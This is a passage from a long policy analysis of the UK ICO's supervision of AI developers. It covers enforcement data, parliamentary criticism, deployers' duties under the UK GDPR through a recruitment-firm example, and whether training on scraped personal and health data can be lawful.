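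She could also complain to the ICO. According to Open Rights Group's *ICO's failure to enforce is putting the public at risk*, the ICO closed multiple complaints about Meta's use of people's data for AI while the 2025 Act was still a bill. A tribunal can order the ICO to get on with a complaint, but it cannot overturn the ICO's conclusion. Two of the five demands in Open Rights Group's 2026 campaign, *Reset the ICO*, address this weakness by calling for a right of appeal and a right for public interest groups to bring challenges on the public's behalf. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, Brian Plastow, has backed the campaign, according to his office's *Commissioner signs petition to reset the ICO*.

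Formal enforcement would not compensate her either. Fines go to the Treasury, and an order to stop training on forum posts would mainly protect people whose posts the developer had not yet used. She would, however, gain a published finding that the developer broke the law, which she could cite in her own claim. The lack of a remedy for past use is therefore a serious objection to the law on compensation and appeals, but a weaker one to the ICO's choice of supervision.

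### Promises that outsiders cannot check

Outsiders cannot tell whether Cohere, for example, has kept its promise, because they do not know what it promised. This deprives the regulator, which has limited staff, of outside help it needs with checking compliance. If a developer publicly promised to remove health forums from its training data, academics and journalists could prompt the model for text from those forums and report the results.

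The ICO has used persuasion more openly elsewhere. In its campaign on website cookies, it checked the 1,000 most visited UK sites and talked to their owners. By May 2026, 99% passed, and the ICO had sent preliminary enforcement notices to 20 that did not, according to *Objective 1* (2026), a chapter of its 2025/26 annual report. Anyone with a browser can check whether a site asks before setting advertising cookies, but the accounts of the AI programme mention no comparable public test.

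Without such a test, the public has to trust the ICO's own summaries, which are not always consistent. In the same chapter, the ICO estimates that improvements by online platforms have benefited more than one million children. *Temporary Acting Accounting Officer's foreword* (Arnold, 2026) puts the figure at over 11 million. One of the numbers may be an error, but readers cannot tell which.

Supporters of supervision can reply that companies speak more freely in confidence. That is a reason to keep the discussions private, but a much weaker reason to withhold the resulting commitments, since the ICO could publish them and their deadlines without revealing who admitted what. The objection to withholding them would be the easiest of the objections to the programme for the ICO to meet.

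### No finding and no precedent

When the ICO fines a company, it normally publishes a notice explaining what the company did and which rules it broke. In February 2026 it fined Reddit £14.47 million after finding that the site had no robust age check and therefore no lawful basis for using the data of children under 13. Lawyers for other platforms with young users could read the reasoning and apply it to their own clients.

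If the company appeals, a court may also settle the point for everyone. In February 2026 the Court of Appeal ruled in the ICO's case against the retailer DSG, and the ICO welcomed the ruling, saying it restored a clear interpretation of the duty to keep personal data secure. The ten AI developers' commitments establish no facts about any company and give a court nothing to rule on.

Precedents are slow, however. The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in April 2023 over its use of children's data, and an appeal hearing on whether the ICO had followed the right procedure took place in May 2026. Some fines never reach a court. In 2025 the outsourcing company Capita admitted liability for a data breach and agreed to pay £14 million without appealing. Other companies still learned that Capita had gone wrong by taking 58 hours to quarantine an infected device after a security alert. Nobody outside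 the ICO and the developers has a comparable account of what the supervision programme found.

### What companies learn about the cost of breaking the law

The most far-reaching objection is that promises weaken the incentive to take care before launch. Suppose one developer spends a year licensing data and building filters while another scrapes everything and launches first. If the ICO responds by asking the second developer for a clearer privacy policy, that developer keeps its model and its market lead. MLex's *AI products getting to market in UK* reports that an ICO official presented something similar as an advantage, in the view that "light-touch" interventions over training on user data were helping technology platforms get their products to market.

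Some of the best evidence that companies may draw this lesson comes from lawyers who advise them. In *The ICO at a turning point*, Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026), all at the law firm Stephenson Harwood, write that the ICO's handling of reported data breaches may offer organisations "a degree of comfort". In 2025/26 the ICO formally investigated 2% of these reports, closed 91% with informal advice and closed the other 7% without further action. The lawyers conclude that an organisation that cooperates and commits to improving is much more likely to receive advice than a penalty. They add that slow handling of complaints gives organisations more time to put matters right.

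This advice is sensible and encourages companies to cooperate once something has gone wrong. But a company that can expect leniency then has less reason to spend money on complying beforehand. Early compliance matters a great deal for an AI developer, because removing someone's data is easiest before training starts.

The 2% figure includes many minor data breaches, such as an email sent to the wrong address, that do not merit an investigation. Ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock an organisation's files and demand payment, make a fairer comparison over time. According to The Record's *UK privacy regulator has seen 'collapse in enforcement activity,' rights coalition says*, the ICO investigated more than 99% of 605 reported incidents in 2019 and 2020 (about 300 a year), 87 of 1,253 in 2023, and 19 of 440 in the first half of 2024. The rising caseload does not fully explain the lower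 percentage, because the annual number of investigations also fell by more than two-thirds between the first period and 2023.

The size of fines also matters. The legal maximum for the largest developers is billions of pounds, but the ICO's largest fine of 2025/26, against Reddit, was less than £20 million. A developer that expected a penalty of that size would save money by skipping a £20 million safeguard, even if it were certain to be caught.

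### The call for a parliamentary inquiry

On 21 November 2025, more than 70 organisations and individuals asked Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, to open an inquiry into what they called a "collapse in enforcement activity". Open Rights Group's *Information Commissioner's Performance* (2025) contains their full letter. The signatories included Big Brother Watch, Foxglove, the Good Law Project and the children's charity 5Rights Foundation, along with barristers, data protection professionals and legal academics such as Lilian Edwards, Orla Lynskey and David Erdos.

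A 2022 leak at the Ministry of Defence prompted the letter. It exposed a spreadsheet with details of about 19,000 Afghans seeking safety from the Taliban, and the ICO decided not to investigate formally. Early research submitted to Parliament suggested that at least 49 people had died as a result of the leak. The signatories saw the ICO's decision as part of a wider pattern. For example, the ICO had only reprimanded the Electoral Commission after hackers reached the records of 40 million voters. Open Rights Group's *70+ organisations and experts demand action over failing ICO* points out that the commission had not kept its servers up to date.

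The signatories' main figures come from the ICO's review of its "public sector approach", a policy of avoiding fines for public bodies in most cases. After the ICO adopted the policy, the average number of reported breaches rose by 11%. Complaints against public bodies rose by 8%, with the largest increases in justice (21%) and health (12%). The signatories describe a strong correlation between weak enforcement and breaches, and infer that the policy fails to deter.

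These figures are weaker evidence than the letter implies. Breaches may have risen over the same period in companies that the policy did not cover, in which case something else caused the rise. Public bodies that no longer fear a fine may also report more of their breaches, which would be a good result. The signatories do not offer the comparison with the private sector needed to separate these explanations.

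They also argue that private sector enforcement is becoming rare, citing a fall in investigations, fines and orders. This argument is more relevant to AI developers, although the letter never mentions AI. The ICO spares public bodies because a fine on a hospital or police force takes money from public services, and that reason does not apply to Google or Amazon.

John Edwards, then the Information Commissioner, defended the ICO's Ministry of Defence decision before Onwurah's committee in October 2025, a month before the letter. The ICO had called the leak a one-off failure to follow the usual checks, but the BBC later obtained documents recording 49 separate breaches at the ministry over four years. In its 2026 annual report, the ICO describes the case as challenging, involving a court injunction and highly classified information, and says the ministry had assured the regulator that it had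 taken the necessary steps.

The ICO also points to an agreement it signed with the government in January 2026. The government promised to set up a central data protection team, train all civil servants and publish a yearly statement on its compliance. The yearly statement gives the public more to check than the AI developers' commitments do, and the ICO could ask developers for something similar.

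### The ICO's enforcement figures

The critics wrote after a year of exceptionally little enforcement. In *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*, Erdos (2025) found a "severe and serious weakening" of regulation. The ICO had issued two UK GDPR fines, compared with more than 200 each in Germany and Spain, and its reprimands had fallen from 31 to nine. The following year's figures, from the ICO and Bishop and colleagues, are more mixed.

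| Measure | 2024/25 | 2025/26 |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR fines | 2 | 8 |
| UK GDPR enforcement notices | 0 | 2 |
| Reprimands | 9 | 7 |
| Complaints assessed within 90 days | 30% | 27.4% |
| Complaints assessed within six months | 98.4% | 69.5% |

The eight fines came to £32.4 million. The ICO also issued ten fines, totalling £1.4 million, under the separate rules on marketing calls and messages. MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026) reports that £18.3 million of the total was still under appeal in July. Capita agreed not to appeal, so the £18.3 million must include Reddit's fine. None of the fines that the ICO describes in its annual report was for training an AI model.

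The complaints figures are worse. The ICO received 76,743 complaints about data protection, almost twice as many as the year before, and its target, according to Local Government Lawyer, is to assess 80% within 90 days. In their 2025 letter, the signatories had already taken rising complaints as a sign that organisations were neglecting compliance because they did not expect the ICO to act. The ICO attributes the increase to greater public awareness of data rights. Both explanations could be true, and the number of complaints is not enough to tell which matters more.

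The number of fines a regulator issues is also a poor measure of deterrence. A regulator that companies fear may have few breaches to punish, but one they ignore may also issue few fines. Deterrence depends on how likely companies think they are to be caught and what consequences they expect, which a yearly total of fines doesn't measure.

Yearly totals also vary for reasons unrelated to policy. Bishop and colleagues caution that the rise from two fines to eight may only mean that several investigations finished in the same year by chance. The total value of the fines is even less stable, because the Reddit and Capita fines make up 88% of it. Without those two, the ICO's UK GDPR fines against companies and public bodies would have totalled less than £4 million.

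The ICO also rejects counts of fines as a measure of success and says it aims to change behaviour and prevent harm, so it needs to show that behaviour has changed. It says in its annual report that its interventions work best and fastest when they create regulatory certainty and build organisations' capability, and it promises details of the analysis in 2026/27. Until it publishes them, outsiders cannot judge whether supervision works better than fines. A useful measure for AI developers would be the yearly change in how much personal data independent testers can extract from each company's models.

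Open Rights Group's campaign page states that in 2024 the ICO took "regulatory action" in one of 25,582 complaints. This figure also calls for caution, because many complaints concern a late reply to a request for data, which a letter from the ICO may be enough to resolve, and some are unfounded. But it does show how unlikely one person's complaint about an AI model is to lead to formal action.

### The Joint Committee on Human Rights

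Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, made a broader criticism after an inquiry that began in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions. It published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) on 14 September, just over three weeks before the ICO's announcement, so the report's conclusions do not concern the ten commitments.

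The committee found the law on AI "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but none coordinates the work, and the gaps between them will leave some people who are harmed without redress. It also found that people often do not know when AI is being used in ways that affect their rights. This is a particular problem for data protection, because people who do not know that a model contains their data will not complain or sue. The committee also examined regulators' funding and technical expertise, and how far individuals can get redress through them.

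Another of the committee's findings supports the ICO's decision to go directly to the companies that train the models. The committee said developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, the organisations that use their systems, which are often smaller and less able to spot risks. It wants responsibility to rest with whoever is best placed to prevent harm. But it differs from the ICO in wanting "strong sanctions" for companies that damage human rights through AI.

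It mainly recommends a new AI regulator and a dedicated AI bill that would ban the most dangerous uses and regulate others according to their risk. The committee also considered requiring approval before high-risk activities begin. Under the ICO's programme, by contrast, companies had trained and released their models before it finished asking them how they had done so.

Ministers are cautious about a new AI law, so the government is unlikely to adopt the committee's central proposal soon. Even if it did, a new regulator would take years to set up, and until then people whose data is already in a model would depend on the ICO and the courts.

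## What the report means for smaller organisations that use AI

The ICO addressed its October expectations to developers, but far more organisations use foundation models than train them. Organisations that use these models have their own duties under the UK GDPR, and a developer's promises to the ICO do not reduce them. If a letting agent pastes a tenant's medical letter into a chatbot for no good reason, the agent breaks the law even if the chatbot's developer has kept all its promises. Heaton, a technology consultant, tells businesses that responsibility for an AI tool rests with them and "for the most part" not with the company that built it.

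The law firm Burges Salmon had been giving clients similar advice since February 2026, when Leiu's *ICO Tech Futures report* reviewed an ICO paper on AI agents. Software has no legal personality, so the organisation that deploys it is responsible for what it does. Leiu advised clients to set a narrow purpose for each system, give it only the data it needs, and complete an impact assessment before using it. These steps make just as much sense for an ordinary chatbot. The ICO's paper was not formal guidance, but Leiu told clients to start reviewing their policies without waiting for detailed rules.

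By May, when the ICO published its AI plan, the firm could identify the standard its clients would eventually have to meet. Ward expects the statutory code to set "binding expectations" for organisations that deploy AI as well as those that develop it, and sees the ICO's consultation on automated decision-making as an early sign of what the code will contain. "Binding" is slightly too strong, because courts only have to take the code into account, but a small business that departs from it will need a good reason.

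Both articles assume that a business can learn enough about its supplier to follow their advice, but this may be the hardest part for a small business.

### Who is controller and who is processor

A company's role depends on what it decides in practice, and it can have different roles for different uses of the same data. The developer that chose the training data is the controller for the training, regardless of who later buys access to the model. A customer that puts someone's details into the model for its own purposes is the controller for that use. The developer's role in that use depends on the product and on what else the developer does with the details.

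| How the business uses the model | Role of the business | Usual role of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, through a personal account | Controller for entering the data | Controller, if it keeps or trains on chats for its own purposes |
| Chatbot, through a business account | Controller | Processor |
| Programming interface, inside the business's own software | Controller | Processor |
| Model fine-tuned on the business's data, hosted by the developer | Controller for the fine-tuning and the use | Processor |
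| Model that the business runs on its own computers | Controller | None in the use of the model |

A programming interface (API) lets a business's software send text to a model and receive the reply. The business decides what its software sends and how long it stores the answers, so it has more to get right than a chatbot customer does. It also has more control, since it can program the software to remove names and addresses before sending the text. Many small businesses instead buy a finished product from a software company that uses a developer's model. The software company is then usually the processor, and the developer is a sub-processor working for the software company. The software company needs its customer's authorisation to use the developer, and is liable to the customer if the developer mishandles the data.

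Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on one's own examples. A business that fine-tunes a model on customers' emails faces the developer's problem on a smaller scale, because the new model may memorise some of the emails and nobody has a reliable way to remove one afterwards. The business can often avoid this by keeping the emails in an ordinary database and having its software show the model only those relevant to each question. If a customer asks for deletion, the business deletes the email from the database.

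Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response 5 things you need to know* describes two ways the ICO has complicated this division. First, a developer that uses a customer's data to improve its own product is a controller for that work, even if the customer benefits. Second, the ICO recognises that deployers of "closed access" models, which customers can use but not inspect, may have little real control over the processing, because the developer made the important decisions earlier. Its answer is joint controllership, in which two organisations decide the purposes and means of the processing together and must agree who will do what. People can exercise their rights against either organisation.

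Joint controllership prevents a developer from disclaiming responsibility for decisions that only it could have made. It is less attractive for a small deployer, which would share responsibility for a system it cannot change, under an agreement it probably cannot negotiate. Kathryn Wynn, a partner at Pinsent Masons, warned during the ICO's consultation that developers may sell access on non-negotiable terms that assume the customer is the controller and the developer the processor. Wynn said this "one size fits all" approach is unlikely to produce accurate results. A small customer can therefore only partly follow Leiu's advice to define each company's role clearly. It can write down what it believes the roles are, but it cannot make a developer agree, and a wrong label in the contract does not change the legal position.

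The roles also affect who pays compensation. Under the UK GDPR, a person harmed by unlawful processing can claim the full loss from any controller that bears some responsibility for it. That controller can then recover a share from the others involved. A small business might therefore have to pay a customer first and then try to recover money from a much larger developer, whose contract may cap what it owes.

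A deployer could also face legal problems if the developer trained the model unlawfully. In a December 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection regulators, said that a company deploying another company's model should carry out an appropriate check that the developer did not build it by processing personal data unlawfully. The check can cover where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. UK law does not require British businesses to follow the EDPB's opinions, but businesses with customers in the EU may have to satisfy regulators who do. The ICO's supervision programme is of little help with such a check because it produced no findings for or against any developer.

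### What a deployer gains from the commitments

The ten developers' changes and promises mainly help a business that uses AI by improving the documents it can read before buying. A business can't describe in its impact assessment what its supplier hasn't explained. If Apple publishes details of its safety measures and exclusion filters, a business considering an Apple model can refer to them in its assessment. Anthropic's updated policy separates the purposes for which it uses non-users' data in developing models, which helps a business answer a customer who asks how the model came to have information about them.

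The commitments also give small customers a reason to ask any of the ten developers what it has changed since October and where it has published the change. A salesperson might otherwise brush these questions aside, but a developer that has already explained something to the regulator will find it awkward to tell a customer that no explanation exists.

The developers made their promises to the ICO, so a customer cannot sue over them unless the developer repeats them in its contract. The two changes that the press described concern data used to develop models, not the handling of customer records that a business uploads. The commitments also don't help a business judge whether a model does a particular job accurately or fairly. A supplier that advertised its product as "ICO approved" because its developer was among the ten would be misleading its customers, since the ICO approved no products.

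### A recruitment firm that summarises CVs

Suppose a consultant at a ten-person recruitment firm wants to upload 200 CVs for a warehouse manager's job to a general-purpose chatbot and get a half-page summary of each. The ICO's *Response to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) notes that in April 2023 the regulator set out questions for developers and deployers to ask about generative AI. For this firm, most of the work is answering questions like these before uploading any CVs.

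The firm is the controller because it collected the CVs, wants the summaries and chose the chatbot. On a business account that keeps chats out of training, the developer is probably its processor. If the consultant uses a free personal account, the developer may keep the CVs and train on them for its own purposes. The firm will then have unintentionally disclosed 200 people's work histories to another controller. The cheapest safeguard is a rule that staff use only the firm's own account, with training switched off.

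The firm will probably rely on legitimate interests as its lawful basis. Consent is a poor fit because candidates may fear losing the job if they refuse. The purpose in the firm's written assessment is to read applications faster. To judge whether this use of personal data is necessary, the firm should ask whether the consultant could read the 200 CVs instead, which would take ten hours at three minutes each, or whether the chatbot could work from CVs without names and addresses. The firm must also weigh its purpose against the interests of candidates, who expect an agency to read their CVs but may not expect it to pass them to an AI company. Its case is much stronger if it clearly tells candidates about this and gives them a way to object.

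Some CVs will contain special category data, such as a trade union post or a gap explained by cancer treatment. The extra legal conditions for using this data are awkward for a small agency to meet. The simplest solution is to ask candidates to leave such details out and to delete any that remain before uploading the CVs. Doing that properly requires someone to look at every CV, which uses up part of the time the chatbot was meant to save.

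Summaries that a consultant reads alongside the CVs might not be risky enough to require an impact assessment, but a ranking that decides who gets an interview very probably would be. The firm should write one either way, because it would need to do most of the same thinking to defend itself later. The assessment might record that the chatbot could invent a qualification, omit a forklift licence that the job requires, or describe a career break in a way that disadvantages mothers. A sensible safeguard would be for the consultant to open the original CV before rejecting anyone.

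This safeguard also matters under the law on automated decisions. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* reports that new rules under section 80 of the 2025 Act took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision with a significant effect on someone now counts as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. The organisation must then tell the person affected about the decision, and let them challenge it and have a human review it. A consultant who rejects 150 candidates after glancing at the chatbot's summaries could have trouble showing meaningful involvement, even if they entered each rejection themselves.

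The firm's privacy notice should say that it uses an AI service to summarise applications, what the service receives, how long the firm keeps the results and how to object. "We may use technology to improve our services" would be too vague. The notice should also name the supplier or at least describe the type of company. Candidates should see the notice when they apply. If the firm finds CVs on a jobs website, it generally has to give the candidates this information within a month, or when it first contacts them if that is sooner.

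Before signing up, the firm should put some questions to the supplier:

- Do you use our chats or files for training or for improving your products, and can we turn this off for every member of staff?
- How long do you keep deleted chats, uploaded files and backups?
- In which countries do you store the data, and which other companies receive it?
- How have you tested the model for errors and for differences in how it treats men and women or people of different ethnic backgrounds?
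- What have you changed or promised since the ICO's October report, and where can we read about it?

The answers to the first three questions are often in the supplier's published terms. The question about testing is harder to answer, because the developer of a general chatbot may never have tested it on warehouse managers' CVs.

The law prescribes much of the contract. A processor must act only on the firm's instructions, keep the data secure, help the firm respond to people's requests, delete or return the data at the end, and show that it complies. Large suppliers usually put these terms in a standard document that a small customer accepts or declines as a whole. The firm should check that the document applies to the account it is buying and that transfers outside the UK have a legal basis. It should also read the supplier's rules on acceptable use. Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence*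 explains that a developer relying on broad benefits to justify training must make sure they materialise, for example by restricting what customers may do and enforcing the restrictions. A developer might forbid customers to make hiring decisions without human review.

Suppose an unsuccessful candidate asks the firm to erase everything it holds about her. The firm normally has one month to respond. It needs to search its inbox, CV folders, saved summaries, and the chatbot's history and uploaded files. It also needs to tell employers who received her CV about the erasure. It can keep records the law requires, such as certain records that employment agencies must hold about job-seekers for at least a year, but it has to explain this to her. If the supplier is a processor, the firm instructs it to delete its copies.

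If the supplier has trained a model on her CV, the firm cannot undo that. It can only pass on her request and tell her whom to contact. If the developer also scraped her blog years ago, the firm had no part in that, and she would have to contact the developer herself. Sorting out the roles in advance helps because a firm that knows which situation applies can answer her in a few sentences.

### Whether small buyers can check their suppliers

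All this advice depends on customers being able to get information about the AI they use. A ten-person recruitment firm has little chance of examining a foundation model's training data, and even a much larger customer cannot inspect the internals of a closed-access model.

A small customer can still test a model on its own tasks without understanding how the model works internally. The recruitment firm could invent 20 CVs, ask the model to summarise them, and compare each summary with the original. It could then change only the names, for example from Emily to Mohammed, and see whether the tone of the summaries changes. This would take an afternoon and might well expose a serious fault.

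A test of 20 summaries can miss rarer mistakes. If the chatbot makes a serious mistake in one summary out of 50, the test will find none about two-thirds of the time. The firm would need to check about 150 summaries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It will produce that many in normal use, so checking a sample every month is more realistic than trying to check enough before launch.

Testing of this kind also doesn't show how the supplier stores data or what it trained the model on. For security, a customer can ask for an independent auditor's report, which many large suppliers already have. These reports usually don't cover whether the training data was lawful. A business cannot check that from outside, and thousands of small businesses would waste effort trying when one regulator could do it for all of them.

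In November 2024 the ICO published the results of audits of companies that supply AI recruitment tools. It found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that some guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their names. It made almost 300 recommendations. A recruiter could read the results and ask its own supplier about the same faults. The supervision of foundation model developers could have been just as useful to deployers, but the ICO has published much less detail about what each company was doing wrong.

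The recruitment example supports the Joint Committee on Human Rights' view that developers are too free to pass liability to their customers when it comes to training data, which the firm can neither inspect nor influence. It supports that view less well when it comes to how the chatbot is used, because only the firm knows whether its consultant reads the original CVs, and a developer could not reasonably be held responsible for that.

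### What help the ICO has promised

In May the ICO set out its AI plans for the following 12 months. According to Ward, one of its two aims is to clarify what data protection law requires of organisations that deploy AI. The most relevant item for small buyers is a transparency resource, which Linkomies describes as helping organisations, especially small and medium-sized businesses and public bodies, carry out due diligence on "off the shelf" cloud-based AI tools. The recruitment firm's chatbot is one of these tools.

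The resource's usefulness will depend on its form. A list of questions would save the firm from writing its own, but suppliers could ignore them or reply with marketing material. A standard disclosure form would help more, because each supplier would fill it in once, in the same order and with the same definitions, and a customer could then compare two chatbots in half an hour. The ICO could use what it learned from the ten developers to identify which questions companies tend to answer vaguely.

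The statutory code will matter to deployers too, and the ICO has promised separate guidance on AI agents. It also plans a guide to help the public make informed decisions about online AI tools, which may lead more job applicants to ask recruiters what happens to their CVs. The ICO will also simplify its innovation services and its regulatory sandbox, a scheme in which organisations develop a product with the regulator's advice. Linkomies reports that the aim is to make these easier to use for organisations that develop or deploy AI. A recruiter that only wants to summarise CVs is unlikely to need the sandbox, but a start-up selling CV software to hundreds of recruiters might, and its customers would benefit from the advice it received.

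Until the new resources are available, a small business has to rely on the existing law, the ICO's general guidance and its supplier's documents. It can reduce its risk most by limiting what it uploads, because it can do this without anyone else's cooperation. A recruiter that removes names, addresses and health details before using the chatbot exposes its candidates to less harm if the supplier turns out to have kept the chats.

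## Can foundation models comply with UK data protection law?

According to Privacy Laws & Business, the ICO acknowledged in October 2026 that developers find it hard to train models lawfully. It referred to "technical challenges" and said it was raising "these boundaries of the law" with the government. The wording is cautious, since a challenge isn't necessarily impossible to meet, but it leaves the ten companies' commitments open to two readings.

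On one reading, the commitments are the best result available. If nobody knows how to remove one person's data from a trained model, ordering a developer to do so would not work, but a promise to reduce the risk might help. On another reading, the commitments cover up a breach that the regulator has decided to tolerate. The developers chose to train on scraped data. The UK GDPR requires a controller to build compliance into its processing from the start, and a company that cannot do something lawfully normally has to stop doing it.

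The UK GDPR allows for technical limits in some of its requirements but not in others. Developers can take the state of the art and cost into account when deciding how to keep data secure and design for data protection. The duty to inform people is also flexible, since a public notice is sometimes enough. But the law makes no such allowance in requiring a lawful basis or in banning the use of special category data without a legal condition. The two readings therefore have to be tested against each duty separately.

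One example can illustrate all of them. Suppose that in 2016 a member of an allotment society's web forum wrote that the treasurer, Margaret Ellery, was standing down because her multiple sclerosis had got worse. In 2024 a developer scraped the forum along with millions of other sites and trained a model on it. Margaret did not write the post and has never heard of the developer.

The ICO and the EDPB, the EU regulators' joint board, set out their main positions a week apart in December 2024, the ICO (2024) in its response to its consultations on generative AI and the EDPB in Opinion 28/2024. The opinion covered legitimate interests and whether models contain personal data, but not special category data. The EDPB addressed that subject in July 2026 in *Guidelines 03/2026*, a draft about scraping the web to train generative AI, which was open for comment until 30 October. Neither EDPB document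 binds the ICO, but UK and EU law are still close on these points, and the developers sell the same models in both markets.

### Legitimate interests and web scraping

The EDPB agrees with the ICO that legitimate interests is the realistic lawful basis for training on scraped data. The ICO rules out consent partly because people must be able to withdraw it, which they could hardly do if withdrawal meant retraining the model. Both regulators apply the same three-step test for legitimate interests, with somewhat different emphasis.

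| Step | ICO | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A specific interest, with evidence of the benefits; a developer should not assume that a general benefit to society is enough | A lawful, clearly stated and real interest; if a general-purpose model has no settled use yet, the developer should describe its objective, such as whether it is commercial or scientific |
| Necessity | The developer must explain why it cannot use another source, such as licensed data | There must be no equally effective and less intrusive method, such as a narrower scrape, synthetic data or pseudonymised data |
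| Balance | A developer is likely to struggle if people know too little to exercise their rights | The outcome depends on how sensitive the data is, what people could reasonably expect and what safeguards the developer adds |

The ICO changed its mind most about necessity. In January 2024 it thought most generative AI training probably needed the volume of data that only scraping provides. By December, after publishers and others in the creative industries objected, it no longer considered the matter settled. The law firm Cooley, which had found the earlier position "seemingly highly permissive", could not see why the ICO thought the small market in licensed data might be enough to train the latest models.

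Cooley's doubt is reasonable about the quantity of text, but the test is whether the developer needs the *personal data*. A developer could need billions of web pages without needing the names on them. A model can learn how people write about illness, or about allotment committees, from a post in which a placeholder has replaced "Margaret Ellery". The EDPB suggests this kind of replacement as a safeguard. Software that removes names makes mistakes, however, and a model with no names in its training data would know nothing about public figures. To avoid the second problem, a developer could keep the names of public figures, such as a prime minister, and replace those of private individuals, such as an allotment treasurer.

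The EDPB gives worked examples of the balancing step, which make its position easier to apply than the ICO's. A developer of a text model will generally pass if it uses only freely accessible content that people have plainly made public themselves, respects objections from copyright holders, limits memorisation, makes rights easy to exercise and names its sources. A company that gathers voice recordings without extra protections to build a voice generator will fail. People who post on a platform that blocks scrapers and forbids AI training would not reasonably expect a developer to scrape their posts.

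The favourable example does not cover Margaret's case because somebody else published the information. She might have expected other members of the society to read the post, but would hardly have expected an AI company to copy it eight years later. The developer's best argument is that one remark among billions has little effect on her, but this depends on how well the developer's safeguards stop the model from repeating the remark. In 2024 the ICO received many suggestions for technical safeguards but too little verifiable evidence to judge whether they worked.

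The ICO's position on scraping has apparently not changed since then, the law firm EM Law (2026) said in May 2026. The expectations the ICO announced in October largely restated existing duties. Jameson, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, finds that the UK and EU guidance broadly agree but differ in practical detail and in the documents they require.

Developers have the technical means to pass this test. They can narrow their scrapes, respect sites that refuse scrapers, and publish a searchable list of the domains they copied and the dates, which the EDPB calls good practice. In December 2024 the ICO said it knew that many developers were not meeting even their basic duty to tell people about scraped data. If a developer is still not meeting that duty, "tolerated breach" is the more accurate description.

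### Special category data that developers collect by accident

According to the ICO's *What are the rules on special category data?*, a controller cannot use special category data, such as a diagnosis, without valid explicit consent or another condition that allows it, however good its reasons. The ICO has no power to authorise such use.

None of the obvious conditions fits Margaret's diagnosis. She has not given explicit consent, and another member, rather than Margaret herself, made the information public. The condition for scientific research requires the research to be in the public interest, which is hard to show for training a commercial chatbot. The Data Protection Act 2018 also lists purposes of "substantial public interest", such as preventing fraud, but training a general AI model is not among them.

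Not wanting the information does not help the developer either. The ICO said in 2024 that data protection law also applies to "incidental" processing, and that a controller's intentions do not decide whether data is special category data. It allows one exception, for data from which someone could infer an illness but nobody intends to. That exception does not cover the forum post, which states the illness outright.

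In *UK Information Commissioner's Office launches AI and biometrics strategy* (2025), A&O Shearman called the choice of condition a matter of debate and asked the ICO to clarify it. Six days after the ICO's October announcement, Jameson still called the subject "a known problem without a solution".

The EDPB has proposed a way round the problem. It relies on *GC and Others*, a 2019 case in which four people had asked Google to remove links to pages containing sensitive information about them. The EU's Court of Justice held that the ban on using such data does apply to a search engine, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, a search engine has to check a page when the person concerned asks, and does not have to vet the whole web beforehand. The EDPB thinks a developer may be able to use the same reasoning if it meets four conditions:

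- Its processing is similar in relevant ways to a search engine's.
- It collects special category data only incidentally and never on purpose.
- It cannot, or can hardly, tell whether and how far the scrape includes such data, and so cannot prevent the collection.
- It takes the measures within its power to stop the data from spreading.

To meet the last condition, the developer has to filter before collecting, delete what it finds afterwards, test whether the finished model reveals sensitive data, and monitor the outputs for as long as the model is in use. It also has to delete data on request when a person plausibly shows that the data belongs to a special category.

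The ICO had warned developers against this line of argument in December 2024. It accepted that search engines and AI developers collect data in similar ways, but pointed out that a search engine indexes pages while a generative model combines information into something new. Search engines can also delist a page on request, and AI developers had nothing comparable. These objections are strong, and they concern the first of the EDPB's conditions. The EDPB in effect answers them by requiring developers to build something comparable, through deletion on request and output filters.

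A UK court could still side with the EDPB. The *GC* judgment predates the end of the Brexit transition period, so most UK courts must still follow it, although the Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court can depart from it. If a court applied it, Margaret's post would be a fairly good case for the developer, which had no reason to expect medical information on an allotment forum. The result would be different if the post had appeared on a forum for people with multiple sclerosis, because the developer could have predicted that it would find medical information there and left the whole site out.

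Without the *GC* reasoning, developers cannot comply fully by filtering. If a scrape contains ten million posts about identifiable people's health and a filter catches 99% of them, 100,000 remain, and no legal condition exists for processing them. The law as written then conflicts with the ordinary way of training a model, and the ICO is tolerating a breach that it could end only by ordering developers to stop training on large scrapes of the web.

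### Whether a trained model contains personal data

Some developers told the ICO in 2024 that their models do not "store" personal data. A model consists of numbers and contains no readable file about any individual. But training can fit those numbers so closely to a passage that the model can reproduce it. Researchers call this *memorisation*, and they use the term *extraction* for recovering the passage from the model.

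How much a model memorises varies greatly from one text to another. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues estimated how likely more than a dozen models that anyone can download were to reproduce short passages from dozens of books word for word. Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024, had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce passages of 50 tokens, or a few dozen words, at least half the time. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the figure was 0.13%. A likely reason is that a popular book appears online many times, in copies, quotations and reviews.

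A single post on an allotment forum is much more like the obscure novel, so the model has probably not memorised it unless other members quoted it in their replies or archive sites copied the forum. This is reassuring about Margaret, but a very low rate of memorisation across billions of passages can still leave many other people in the training data exposed, and none of them can tell from the average whether they are affected.

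The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 sets a demanding test for whether a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous. The likelihood that someone could extract training data about individuals directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that a user could obtain such data through queries, whether on purpose or not. The developer must consider all the means anyone is reasonably likely to use, and the regulator decides case by case. If a model passes, the GDPR does not apply to the model itself, although it still applies to any personal data people later put in. A company that downloads a copy of a model that fails the test may be handling the personal data inside it.

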